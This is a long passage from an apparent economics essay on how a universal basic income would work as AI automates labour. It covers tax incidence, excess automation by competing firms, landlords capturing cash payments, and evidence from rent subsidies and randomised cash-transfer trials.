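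As long as some essential tasks require people, a substantial share of income goes to wages. Once AI can do all of these tasks, the instructions for doing them become plentiful, because anyone who owns the software can copy it onto every suitable machine. Hardware is then the scarce input, so the share of income that goes to the owners of physical capital approaches 100%, and the shares that go to workers and AI software approach zero.

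Growiec and colleagues measure inequality mainly by the variance of incomes. An equal payment to everyone doesn't change that variance, so any reduction has to come from the tax that funds it. If one person has $10,000 a year and another $90,000, giving each of them $10,000 leaves the gap at $80,000 but cuts the ratio of their incomes from 9:1 to 5:1, which most people would call a reduction in inequality. Growiec and colleagues accept that other measures would show a slight effect.

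The choice of tax matters on any measure. A tax on AI software, such as a "token tax" on the pieces of text a model processes, can reduce inequality at first because very few people own the leading models, but it stops doing so as software's share of income shrinks. A tax on physical capital, including chips and robots, continues to reduce inequality because income shifts to the owners of that capital. A consumption tax reduces inequality by less, since it falls on everyone's spending rather than specifically on the owners of scarce hardware. A land tax is attractive because nobody can move land abroad, though natural resources now account for less than 5% of income.

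Giving everyone a stake in the capital would have much the same effect on incomes as taxing it. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital, and they would ban people from selling their stakes because ownership might otherwise become concentrated again. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed is a similar idea.

They also warn against fixing the payment in dollars. If average income grows by 10% a year, a fixed payment loses almost half its value relative to that income within seven years, even if prices are stable. Indexing the payment to capital income would prevent this.

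The framework leaves out how people respond to the taxes. It assumes that owners keep accumulating capital, whereas in Daruich and Fernández's model the loss of capital accounts for half of the fall in output. A high tax on chips and robots, whose supply limits growth, might slow their production or move it to another country. Growiec and colleagues recognise the danger of capital flight and call for international cooperation, but they do not estimate how much revenue a government could raise before investment suffered. Their ranking of taxes therefore shows who would pay, but gives little indication of how large a payment the economy could afford.

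### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a basic income would not slow the rate at which firms replace workers, even if firms were automating so much that they hurt themselves. Workers are also customers, so a firm that dismisses staff reduces spending in its market. But its rivals lose most of those sales, which weakens the firm's incentive to hold back.

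Suppose seven identical firms compete in a market. Each job pays $1,000 a week, and an AI system can do it for $300, which saves the firm $700. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each dismissal reduces the firms' total sales by $350 a week, half of the worker's $700 in lost income. The firms share sales equally, so the one that dismisses the worker loses $50 in sales and its six rivals lose $300 between them.

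Suppose the cost of organising automation rises steadily from zero for a firm's easiest job to $1,000 a week for its hardest. Each firm would automate 65% of its jobs, stopping when the next would cost $650, which is the $700 saving minus its own $50 of lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full $350 of sales they lose between them and stop at 35%.

The general formula for the excess, as a share of all jobs, is:

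excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Here *ℓ* is the spending lost for each automated job, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how steeply the cost of automating rises. In the example, $350 × 6/7 ÷ $1,000 gives 0.30, the difference between 65% and 35%. The formula applies when both shares are between zero and 100%. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate too much. With very many firms, each would ignore the loss and automate 70% of its jobs, twice the joint optimum.

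Owners and workers are both worse off at 65% automation than at 35%. For each original job, automation adds about $61 a week to profits at 35%, but only $16 at 65%. The original workers' average income falls to $755 a week at 35% and $545 at 65%.

Even a firm that knows all this does best by automating 65%, whatever the others do. The conflict is sharpest when automation has no organising costs and AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs $800 a week, a firm that replaces a worker saves $200 and loses $50 in sales, so it gains $150. If all seven firms replace everyone, each saves $200 per job but loses $350 in sales, leaving it $150 worse off per job. A promise to hold back would not last, because every firm would gain by breaking it.

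A basic income gives people more to live on, but it doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate, because it adds the same amount to the firm's sales whether or not it automates. In the example, the next dismissal still saves $700 and costs the firm $50, so the firm still automates 65% of its jobs. If higher sales attracted seven more firms to the market, each would bear only $25 of the loss from each dismissal and would automate 67.5% of its jobs. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either, because the same level of automation gives the highest profit before and after tax.

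Payments that go only to dismissed workers do reduce the excess. If these workers recovered 65% of their lost wages instead of 30%, each dismissal would remove $175 from the market and the excess would halve. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated job, $300 in this example, which makes a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose.

Their argument depends on dismissed workers recovering less than they lost. If new jobs fully replaced the old wages, the excess automation would disappear, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. They consider both outcomes unlikely, since workers who lost their jobs in the past have usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the goods in question, and the excess shrinks if they do.

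Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also count wages and profits in money rather than purchasing power. In the basic version of their model, firms make the same quantity of goods however many jobs they automate, so when spending falls, prices fall too, and every remaining dollar buys more. They acknowledge that counting in money understates what consumers gain when AI also raises output. The model also has no central bank to support total spending. On the other hand, it covers a single market, so it leaves out the way layoffs in one market reduce sales in others.

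The paper does not claim that the trap has already taken effect. The clearest sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which, according to the paper, would take more job losses than had happened by March 2026. The paper suggests looking for evidence of the trap in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

### Responses the models have to assume

Some models of basic income leave out effects that others depend on. The Jain Family Institute's *A Critical Review of Macroeconomic Models for Guaranteed Income* (2022) compares six models, including an early version of Daruich and Fernández's, which differ in how they fund the payment and change existing benefits. It also describes how a payment to parents could raise employment. A parent spends the money on childcare and takes a job, the childcare centre hires more staff, and the new staff spend their wages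 in local shops. This works only if the centre can find people who are not already working. In Daruich and Fernández's model, only chance keeps willing workers out of work, so extra spending cannot create jobs for them.

A single assumption can determine whether a model predicts that a basic income makes people work more or less. Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, models people who work, spend and trade shares, and who receive equal parts of a pool funded from everyone's wages. Each person also has a belief about how others will change their hours in response to his or her own, and an "influence parameter" sets the strength of this effect. More redistribution leads people to work less when the parameter is below one and to work more when it is above one. If wages are constant, welfare moves in the same direction as work for small and large values of the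 parameter, but the effects on the stock market follow no such simple pattern. Weston chooses the parameter instead of estimating it from data, so the model shows that both outcomes are possible but not which is likelier.

Trials can measure how people respond to cash over a few years, but they cannot easily show how a permanent payment would affect lifetime saving or the next generation's skills. Those two effects produce much of the loss in Daruich and Fernández's model. An earlier working-paper version found that older people would gain from a basic income, but the later version found average losses at every age.

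The model can't be used to predict inflation because it contains no money. It has only one kind of good, which people can either consume or invest. It also has no land or separate housing market, so it leaves out the possibility that landlords would raise rents in response to the payments.

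## Whether landlords and other owners of scarce assets capture the payment

Suppose a town has 100 flats, no room to build more, and 101 households that want to live there. Each household can spare $1,200 a month for rent, so a flat costs $1,200 and one household has to live elsewhere. The government then starts paying every household $400 a month. No household wants to miss out on a flat, so each adds the $400 to its bid, and the rent rises to $1,600, which gives the landlords the tenants' whole payment.

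The reasoning goes back to David Ricardo, who in 1817 explained the rent of farmland as the difference between what a field yields and what the worst field in use yields for the same work. If a good field yields 100 bushels of wheat and the worst yields 60, farmers will pay up to 40 bushels to rent the good one. When a growing population pushes farmers onto land that yields only 50, the rent of the good field rises to 50 bushels, although its owner has not improved it.

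The American writer Henry George extended this argument to cities and machines in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). Every worker and firm needs land, so when inventions raise output, landowners can charge more rent and leave workers little better off. By the same reasoning, landowners would capture most of a basic income, because it raises what people can pay for land without adding any land.

Ibrahima Dramé made this point in the Henry George School of Social Science's reply to Musk, but he still accepted the case for cash payments and asked only how to stop them from inflating land prices. *Not even robots can make Universal Basic Income work*, published by ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, extends the objection to energy and raw materials. It argues that robots might be able to build the penthouses Musk promised everyone, but there may not be enough cement.

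Materials are a weaker example of a scarce asset than land. When lithium becomes expensive, companies open new mines and battery makers look for substitutes, but nobody can add a square mile to the middle of Manhattan. A penthouse is a better example than the cement used to build it, because each building has only one top floor.

### How much the landlord gets

The landlords in the 100-flat town take everything because nobody can build and because tenants would sooner hand over the full $400 than share a flat or move away. Economists use elasticities to measure how far real places differ from this. The supply elasticity of housing is the percentage by which the amount of housing grows when rents rise by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which tenants cut back when rents rise by 1%, for example by taking a smaller flat or a lodger. For small changes:

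rise in rent = rise in demand at the old rent ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If tenants who earn $4,000 a month and pay $1,200 of it in rent receive another $400, their income rises by 10%. If that makes them want 5% more housing, and their price elasticity of demand is 0.5, rents in a city where nobody can build rise by 5% ÷ 0.5, or 10%. The landlord gets $120 of the $400 and the tenant keeps $280.

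Most cities can add some housing when prices rise. Eriksen and Ross (2015), in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, cite estimates of supply elasticity ranging from 0.60 in Miami to 5.45 in Wichita, Kansas, with an average of 1.75 for US metropolitan areas. The table applies the formula to these figures. Its last column shows what landlords would get if the government instead paid part of every tenant's rent.

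| Housing market | Supply elasticity | Rise in monthly rent | Landlord's share of the $400 in cash | Landlord's share of a rent subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build | 0 | $120 | 30% | 100% |
| Miami | 0.60 | $55 | 14% | 45% |
| US average | 1.75 | $27 | 7% | 22% |
| Wichita | 5.45 | $10 | 3% | 8% |

Landlords gain much more from the subsidy than from cash because the subsidy makes housing cheaper relative to everything else, while tenants can spend cash on anything. Landlords would capture all of the cash, as in the 100-flat town, only if tenants wanted much more housing and hardly cut back as rents rose. If tenants wanted 10% more housing and their demand elasticity were only 0.3, rents in the city that cannot build would rise by a third, or $400.

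These figures assume that builders have had time to respond. New homes take years, so in the first months of a basic income, rents even in Wichita would respond much as they would in the city that cannot build. A permanent payment would give builders a reason to add homes, provided planning rules let them. Supply elasticity depends on those rules as well as on coastlines and mountains, so a government can reduce the share landlords capture by permitting more homes. Tenants can also move, because a UBI pays the same everywhere. Someone who no longer needs to live near a job can leave Miami for Wichita and keep the same payment.

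### How the source of the money changes the result

At current rents, the tenants in the example want to spend $60 of their $400 on housing. If the government creates the money, nobody else cuts back, so the full $60 adds to housing demand and pushes up rents, on top of any effect the new money has on prices in general. If it instead taxes $400 from other people in the same housing market, and they spend $40 less on housing, demand rises by only $20.

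Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives the general rule from a model of an economy with one good in fixed supply. A transfer changes the price of that good in proportion to the difference between what the recipient adds to spending on it and what the payer cuts. If the two amounts are equal, the price does not change. A transfer from rich to poor can therefore raise rents, lower them or leave them unchanged.

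This creates a problem for plans to fund a basic income from AI profits. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) uses US figures on share ownership and spending to estimate that an extra dollar of AI gains for shareholders raises consumption by only about 1.6 cents. On that estimate, taxing away $400 of these gains would cut total spending, including on housing, by about $6. Paying out the $400 as basic income would therefore raise rents almost as much as if the government had created the money. A tax on ordinary wages would restrain rents better, but it would take the money from people who would miss it more.

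A land tax can directly recover the extra rent that landlords receive. In the city that cannot build, the $120 rise in rent comes entirely from the land, because the buildings are the same as before. An 80% tax on the rental value of land would recover $96 of it, which the government could pay out again. George proposed a similar dividend for every citizen, funded by rising land values.

In theory, landlords cannot pass a land tax on to tenants, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay and the tax does not reduce the amount of land. A tax on buildings discourages construction and so raises rents. In practice, landlords may be able to pass on some of a land tax too. In Berkeley, California, landlords whose property-tax bills jumped passed on 50 to 89 cents of each extra dollar to new tenants. That tax covers buildings as well as land, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests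 that some landlords had been charging less than they could. A new land tax would also hurt people who had recently bought land at a price that assumed no such tax.

### Evidence from rent subsidies

Governments have often expanded or cut housing subsidies, so economists have been able to study how landlords respond. Susin's *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing* has the most alarming result. US housing vouchers pay part of the rent for some poor households, but most poor households receive nothing. Susin compared rent increases in the 90 biggest metropolitan areas from 1974, when vouchers began, to 1993. Poor households' rents rose faster where vouchers were more plentiful, and he estimated that vouchers had raised them by 16% on average. Poor households without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more in rent, while those with vouchers received $5.8 billion, so the poor as a group lost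 $2.4 billion.

Critics pointed out that housing quality in the poorest neighbourhoods had changed a good deal over the nineteen years of the comparison, and that cities with many vouchers may have differed in other ways that affected rents. Eriksen and Ross tried to avoid both problems by following 8,388 individual rental homes between 1997 and 2003. Over that period, the number of vouchers grew by an average of 18% across the 134 areas they studied. They found that a 10% increase in vouchers changed average rents by 0.07%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

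That average includes both increases and decreases in rent. Ten per cent more vouchers raised rents by about 0.4% for homes priced near the programme's rent ceiling and lowered them by about 1% for the cheapest homes, which is consistent with recipients moving to better homes. In cities with a supply elasticity below 1, rents near the ceiling rose by 2.3%. A larger rise is expected where housing supply responds less to price, though Eriksen and Ross could observe only the first year or two after the expansion.

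French landlords seem to have done much better. After a reform in the early 1990s made housing benefit more generous, Fack (2006), in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, found that each extra euro raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. Students used the money to move out of their parents' homes, and builders did not keep up with the demand. Trevien later compared similar French towns over a longer period. Rents for homes with three or more rooms were still higher in 2000–2016, and the supply of these homes had not grown. The effect on rents for smaller flats faded after the 1990s, by which time developers had built more one-room flats.

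Two British studies appear to contradict each other. Gibbons and Manning (2006), in *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, examined cuts in 1996 and 1997 that applied only to new claimants. Compared with existing claimants, new claimants received 10–15% less benefit and paid 6–11% less rent, which implies that landlords bore 60% to two-thirds of the cut. Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019), in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, studied the cuts of 2011 and 2012, which reached about a million households at different times, depending on the month their claim had begun. They compared tenants whose benefit had already fallen with those still waiting for the cut, and found that rents hardly changed and tenants bore about 90% of the cut.

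Brewer and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Some tenants in their data, such as young single people whose benefit covered a flat of their own, could rent more housing than they needed. When the subsidy fell, these tenants could economise, and their landlords bore more than a third of the cut. Tenants who had only the basics could not give up much, so they bore the cut themselves. The cuts of the 1990s fell on claimants with the highest rents for their household size, who also had room to economise. The same explanation may account for some of the French result, since students can often stay with their parents. Landlords likewise took about four-fifths of a voucher for students in central Jerusalem.

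If a subsidy raises every rent in a city equally, comparing tenants within that city will not reveal the increase. *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies*, by Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, found that large increases in housing allowances in Finland had little or no effect on the rents of the homes concerned relative to other homes. But *Housing allowance has less impact on rents than previously believed*, an account of related work from VATT, the Finnish government's economic research institute, warned that such results do not show whether the allowance system raises rents in general. A universal payment would act on the general level of rents, because every tenant would receive it.

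### Why cash should behave differently

As long as the rent is below a set ceiling, an American with a housing voucher pays 30% of her income towards it. If her landlord asks for $50 more, the government pays it, so she has little reason to bargain or look elsewhere. Someone with a basic income pays the $50 herself. Collinson and Ganong show in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* that voucher rules affect who benefits. Raising the ceiling across a whole metropolitan area mainly benefited landlords, while linking it to rents in each neighbourhood helped tenants move to areas with less crime and poverty.

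When a rent subsidy makes housing cheaper, tenants who respond strongly to price rent more of it, and landlords get a larger share of the payment. If the same tenants receive cash instead, they cut back as rents rise, and landlords get less. The French students are therefore a poor guide to what students would do with a basic income.

Some of the subsidies studied worked more like cash. In the 1970s an American experiment offered housing allowances to everyone with a low enough income in Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. Homes had to meet a minimum standard, but the allowance did not depend on the rent a household paid. Researchers found no significant effect on market rents compared with similar cities, though both were medium-sized towns, unlike San Francisco or London. In Britain, at least half of the tenants that Brewer and colleagues studied already paid more rent than their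 benefit covered. For them a lower cap was much like losing cash, since it did not change how much more a slightly better flat would cost them. The 10% of the cut that landlords bore overall is close to the table's figures for cash in an average American city.

Higher minimum wages also give people money they can spend as they like. In one simulation for the United States, landlords take about 10 cents of each extra dollar. Bowdle (2025), in *Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?*, notes that earlier researchers found lasting rent increases after minimum wages rose, but reaches a different result with new data on apartment buildings. The comparison with a basic income is imperfect, because minimum wages go only to people with jobs and affect employers' costs.

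This evidence makes it unlikely that landlords and other owners of scarce assets would capture all of a basic income across a whole country. Landlords would likely capture part of it wherever housing is hard to build, and tenants in the most expensive cities would lose the most.

### The owners of capital

Land is an extreme case, but owners of other assets can also gain when supply does not keep up with demand. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), the economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argued that automation increases inequality by raising the return on wealth. Firms that automate need more capital. If saving rose enough to meet that demand, the return would fall back and the gains would go to workers as higher wages. In the model, saving rises too little, so the return stays higher and people who already own wealth gain, while wages can stagnate. These owners gain from automation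 itself, before the government pays out any money.

Automation could also enrich landowners without any payment, if people spend what they save on cheaper goods on bidding for land. Song's model shows when this happens. People have a stock of basic resources, *M*, which they can turn into automated goods or use directly. A third good, such as land, is in fixed supply. Total scarcity rent is then:

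scarcity rent = (β ÷ γ) × (M − qX)

Here *qX* is total spending on automated goods, and *β* and *γ* are the weights people give to the fixed good and to the direct use of resources. Automation raises scarcity rent only if it reduces *qX*.

Suppose resources are worth $100, the two weights are equal, and people put $40 of resources into automated goods. That leaves $60 for direct use, and land also earns $60. Total spending can exceed $100 because landowners spend the rent they receive. Automation then halves the cost of the automated goods. If people buy the same quantity, they spend $20 on them and land earns $80. If they buy twice as much, they still spend $40 and land still earns $60. If they buy three times as much, they spend $60 and land earns $40.

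Abundance could therefore raise tenants' rents. If machines give people as many goods as they want, spending on those goods falls and land becomes more expensive. But even if automated goods cost nothing, land in this example earns no more than $100. Song leaves out construction and migration, either of which could hold rents down further, and has not yet tested the model on data.

Song's model also gives reason to doubt that computing power will be a lasting source of rent, although Growiec and colleagues expected hardware owners to receive almost all income once AI can do every essential task. In the model, a fixed stock of chips loses nearly all its rent if each chip becomes more productive and people want only a limited amount of the output. The rent lasts only if computing capacity continues to limit production. Otherwise, the personal share of computing capacity that Altman has suggested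 giving to everyone would be worth little.

### Whether public ownership meets the objection

If the return on capital rises, one response is to give everyone some capital. In the optimistic scenario Bayraktar simulates, automation raises total consumption by 18%, but consumption by low-skilled households with little wealth falls by 17%, because they lose wages and own few assets. In his pessimistic scenario, raising the share of automation profits that goes to domestic households from zero to 60% increases total consumption by only 1.5%. Households receive these profits in proportion to the wealth they already have, so the poorest still get very little. A public fund that paid everyone the same dividend would avoid this.

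Public ownership may also distort business decisions less than a tax on automation. When Bayraktar changes who owns the profits in the pessimistic scenario, firms automate almost exactly as much as before. A moderate tax on automation reduces it by about a quarter, and a tax high enough to stop it raises no money. Less automation is not necessarily a loss, since it leaves households better off in the pessimistic scenario.

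If a public fund buys shares at the market price, the sellers keep the value of the profits that investors already expect, and the public gains only if later returns exceed the cost of funding the purchase. The fund avoids that cost if it receives the shares as a gift, such as the one OpenAI offered, or through a tax that companies pay in shares. The payments may still be disappointingly small. Liu points out in *Beyond Redistribution* that Altman's earlier plan for a fund based on taxes on land and company valuations was projected to pay each person $13,500 a year after ten years.

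Liu's deeper objection is that executives decide which jobs to automate, and a government that promises to compensate the losers may encourage them to automate more aggressively. Liu wants workers to have a say in these decisions through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining. A public fund could exert some of the same influence by voting its shares, but if it only collected dividends, executives would still make the decisions.

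A fund of company shares does not protect tenants either, because it pays its dividend in cash and landlords can raise the rent in response, as they can with any other cash payment. The public would have to own or tax land to keep the rent as well. Even that does not always make access to land more equal. In Song's model, a person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their shares of purchasing power and land. Suppose the weights are equal, one of two people has 60% of the purchasing power and 40% of the land, and the other has the reverse. Each gets half of the scarce good. If the government divides the land equally, the first person's share rises to 55% and the second's falls to 45%. Dividing the land does narrow the gap when the same people hold most of the money and most of the land.

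## Randomised trials of cash: effects on prices and on hours worked

Rent subsidies and minimum wages are imperfect stand-ins for a basic income. Researchers have also tested cash payments, but most of their trials are far too small to affect prices. The 19th (2024) counted more than 150 guaranteed-income programmes in the United States since 2018, with a little over 50,000 recipients in total, or a few hundred each. One of the most generous paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month in 19 counties in and around Dallas and Chicago. That comes to $12 million a year, too little to noticeably affect rents or shop prices in such large cities.

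Comparing recipients with people in the same area who received little or nothing would not reveal a rise in prices, because both groups face the same prices. To measure inflation, a trial has to pay a large share of the people in some places and far fewer in others, then compare prices between those places.

### A trial large enough to move prices

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial covering 653 villages in Siaya County, a poor farming area in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households. Households qualified if they had a thatched roof, as about a third did. The money arrived by mobile phone in three instalments over eight months and equalled 75% of a recipient household's typical annual spending. Recipients knew that no more would follow.

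The researchers randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to have either one-third or two-thirds of their villages paid. They then chose the villages at random, and GiveDirectly paid every qualifying household in them. In those villages, transfers during the peak 12 months of payments equalled about 16% of a year's local output. By comparison, paying every American $1,000 a month would take about 14% of US output.

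To track prices, surveyors visited all 61 markets in the area every month for at least two years. They asked three sellers for the price of each of 70 products, including grain, goats, nails and soap. The researchers took the middle quote for each product and weighted it by the product's share of household spending. They tested whether a market's prices were higher in months when more money arrived within four kilometres, after allowing for seasonal changes and lasting differences between markets.

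The transfers raised prices by 0.1% on average, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average rise above 0.22%. In the month when the most money arrived near each market, prices were about 0.4% higher, with an upper limit of 1%. No product's price rose by more than 1.2% on average.

Output rose much more than prices. About a year and a half after the payments began, both recipients and households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme. Most of the extra income of households that had received nothing came from wages, as local businesses took in more money and paid more for labour. These households had not been given money by their neighbours or run down their savings.

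Egger and colleagues summarise this chain of spending with a multiplier, the total rise in local output for each dollar sent. Over 27 months, recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar, and about 76 cents of it paid for goods and services produced locally. Whoever received the 76 cents could then spend 76% of it locally, and so on:

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

Direct measurements gave a lower multiplier of 2.5, after adjusting for inflation. Calculating it from spending and from incomes gave nearly the same answer. But the standard error is 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be below 1 or above 4. The price estimates are much more precise. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board. The team published its analysis plans in advance, but these did not fully specify how it would calculate the multiplier.

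The trial provides weaker evidence on whether landowners capture the money. People's estimates of what local land would sell for rose by 9% to 14%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. Land rents did not change significantly either. Many recipients spent money on their own homes, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to tenants in an expensive city.

### Idle mills and empty stalls

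Prices barely rose although people spent much more, and there is little sign that they worked longer hours or that businesses bought more equipment. Egger and colleagues suggested that this was because many businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who waits most of the day for customers can serve twice as many without buying a second mill or staying open longer.

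Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, went back to measure this idle capacity. They surveyed 5,380 businesses in Siaya and Nairobi, and sent observers to discreetly check whether people were working. Workers were busy less than half the time in rural villages, compared with 85% of the time in Nairobi's markets. About 40% of businesses in rural markets said they could produce 10% more at no extra cost, compared with 3% in Nairobi. When asked directly how much of their capacity they used, owners in both places said a little over 60%. The usual figure for American manufacturers is about 80%.

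Walker and colleagues think the slack persists because a business cannot hire half a person or buy half a mill. About 90% of the rural businesses consisted of an owner working alone, who had to be there all day even if serving customers took only a few hours. As demand grows, such a business can sell more at the same price until its owner is fully occupied. After that, the owner raises prices until hiring another worker becomes worthwhile.

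The researchers built these limits into a model of Siaya's economy and simulated the trial. In the simulation, total purchasing power rises by about $1.50 for each dollar sent, and prices rise by 1.3%. In terms of the quantity equation, transfers worth about 4.7% of the area's annual output raise total money income by about 8.5%. Higher prices account for 1.3 percentage points of that increase, so people can buy about 7.2% more.

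The multiplier of 1.5 includes the dollar of transfer itself, whereas the trial's 2.5 counts only output. The model therefore explains a smaller part of the measured gain than the two numbers suggest. It is most useful for showing what happens when an economy has less slack:

| Version of the model | Gain in purchasing power per dollar sent | Rise in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Siaya as it was | $1.54 | 1.3% |
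| All the cash goes to the two largest towns | $1.42 | 2.2% |
| Travel to the five largest markets is much cheaper | $1.25 | 3.4% |
| Businesses can hire any fraction of a worker | $1.14 | 3.3% |
| The same, but nobody can move between farming and other work | $1.00 | 7.7% |

In the last row, the local economy adds nothing to the dollar that recipients gain. Larger transfers also use up slack. When Walker and colleagues quadrupled the payments in their model, prices rose by about 6% in the main version and by 24% in a version where workers could not leave farming to meet the new demand.

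The trial may also have underestimated inflation. Egger and colleagues compared markets near many recipients with markets near few, so they could have missed a price rise that spread across the whole county. Walker and colleagues applied the same method to prices generated by their model and found that it missed 37% of the rise. That error explains only part of the gap between the 1.3% rise the model predicts and the trial's estimates of 0.1% on average and 0.4% at the peak. The model also assumes that sellers don't delay price changes, and such delays may explain some of the rest.

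Another trial will test the explanation. GiveDirectly is paying about $550 to every adult in randomly chosen parts of Malawi's Chiradzulu region, and Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, published their predictions before the results were in. They consider whether prices might stay flat because local businesses have spare capacity or because people spend the money on goods from elsewhere. Both are common in Chiradzulu, where observers found business owners idle or waiting for customers 71% of the time, and only 57% of household spending becomes income in the same area.

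Kim and VanVuren predict no inflation and a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.5, with 1.5 their preferred figure. They expect a smaller multiplier than Kenya's 2.5 mainly because more of the money leaves the area. In their model, people leave their fields to open stalls when customers have more to spend. The new stalls mostly take customers from existing ones, so farm output falls and total sales hardly change. The multiplier is highest if people cannot switch work so quickly.

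The inflation forecast is more robust than the multiplier forecast. Businesses could meet all the new demand even if they had less than half the capacity the researchers estimate. By contrast, Kim and VanVuren predicted a multiplier of 1.83 in an April draft and had lowered it by June.

Whether spare local capacity or outside trade keeps prices down matters for a universal payment. A village can buy from its neighbours as long as they have goods to spare, but if every village receives cash at once, the villages all compete for the same goods. A country can still import many goods, but not haircuts or housing.

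### Where prices did rise

Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, studied a Mexican programme that randomly assigned villages served by few sellers to receive boxes of food, cash of equal value or nothing. Both the food and the cash gave households more to spend, but the food deliveries also increased the supply of food in the village. Prices were significantly lower in the villages that received food than in those that received cash.

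The price changes had only a modest effect on what households could buy in the more developed villages. Cunha and colleagues found much larger changes in the less developed villages and attributed them to weaker links with the outside economy and less competition between shops. The typical village in the Mexican study had four stores, while the typical Kenyan market had 82 businesses. Slack keeps prices down only where sellers have to compete, because a shopkeeper with few rivals can raise prices when customers have more money, even if the shop is half empty.

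In the Philippines, Filmer and co-authors found that cash transfers raised the prices of protein-rich foods by 5% to 7%, and other prices by less. The increases were largest in remote villages, where traders cannot easily bring in perishable food. If a household spends a tenth of its budget on such foods, a 6% rise reduces its purchasing power by about 0.6%. Recipients can easily afford this, but poor neighbours who do not qualify for the payment cannot. Under a universal payment, those neighbours would receive cash too.

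The evidence is mixed on where cash transfers are most likely to raise prices. In the Kenyan trial, the small price rises were slightly larger in remote markets, as in Mexico. But Walker and colleagues reanalysed the Kenyan prices and found the largest rises, above 1.5%, in the busiest markets, where businesses had the least spare capacity. Remote places may have more spare capacity, but they also tend to have fewer competing sellers and worse access to outside goods.

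### What Americans did with $1,000 a month

A study by OpenResearch, the non-profit laboratory founded by Sam Altman, included 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago. It cannot show what a basic income would do to prices, but it gives unusually detailed evidence on work. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised them in January 2026.

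The study recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 from households with low or moderate incomes. From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month and the others $50. The average household had earned about $29,900 in the year before enrolment, so the larger payment raised its income by 40%. Recipients could work as much as they liked without losing the money. The researchers used surveys, official earnings records and phone diaries of how participants spent the day. The final main survey was answered by 96% of participants.

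The payment lowered the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points. This figure combines surveys, which showed a fall of 2.3 points, with official records, which showed a fall of 6.6 points but leave out some gig and contract work. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less on average, a drop of about 5%, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every $1,000 a household received, its other income fell by about $280, leaving it with about $720 more to spend.

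Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. The diaries and surveys ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. They did not find better jobs either, although they could afford to search for longer. Their spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8, but Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

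More leisure is a benefit, and it is the one a shorter working week is meant to provide, though these results disappoint people who hoped that cash would lead to training or new businesses. Nobody required recipients to work less, but they valued the time enough to give up some pay for it, and they used part of the cash to cover the loss.

Most of the fall in hours came from people leaving their main job or staying out of work for longer. Those who remained in work changed their hours much less, perhaps because employers did not offer the choice. Before the payments began, 44% of employed participants said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours than they did. A basic income lets people afford a pay cut in return for a day off each week, but their employer still has to agree to it.

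Smaller American trials have generally found less effect on work. Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year, and researchers found no significant change in employment or hours. A programme that gives low-income mothers $333 a month did not change their employment either. In Compton, California, where payments averaged $450 a month for two years, recipients' other income fell moderately. The trials also differed in who received the money and how researchers measured work, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to payment size alone.

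How long the payments last may also affect how much people work. In the OpenResearch study, the drop in work grew after the first year and seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end, when recipients looked harder for jobs. People who expect the money for life might give up more work, since they would not need a job to replace it later. In Daruich and Fernández's model, a lifelong payment that recipients do not have to fund reduces hours by about twice as much as the trial did.

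### From a trial to a permanent, taxed payment

In both Kenya and the United States, donors outside the local economy supplied the money, so nobody nearby had to spend less. If a tax funded the payments, taxpayers would spend less. Suppose recipients spend 93 cents of each dollar, as in Kenya, and taxpayers would have spent 60 cents of it. Total spending then rises by only 33 cents at first, so we can't use Kenya's multiplier of 2.5 to estimate how much a tax-funded basic income would add to output. But the tax also reduces the pressure on prices, so they could stay nearly unchanged even in an economy with little spare capacity.

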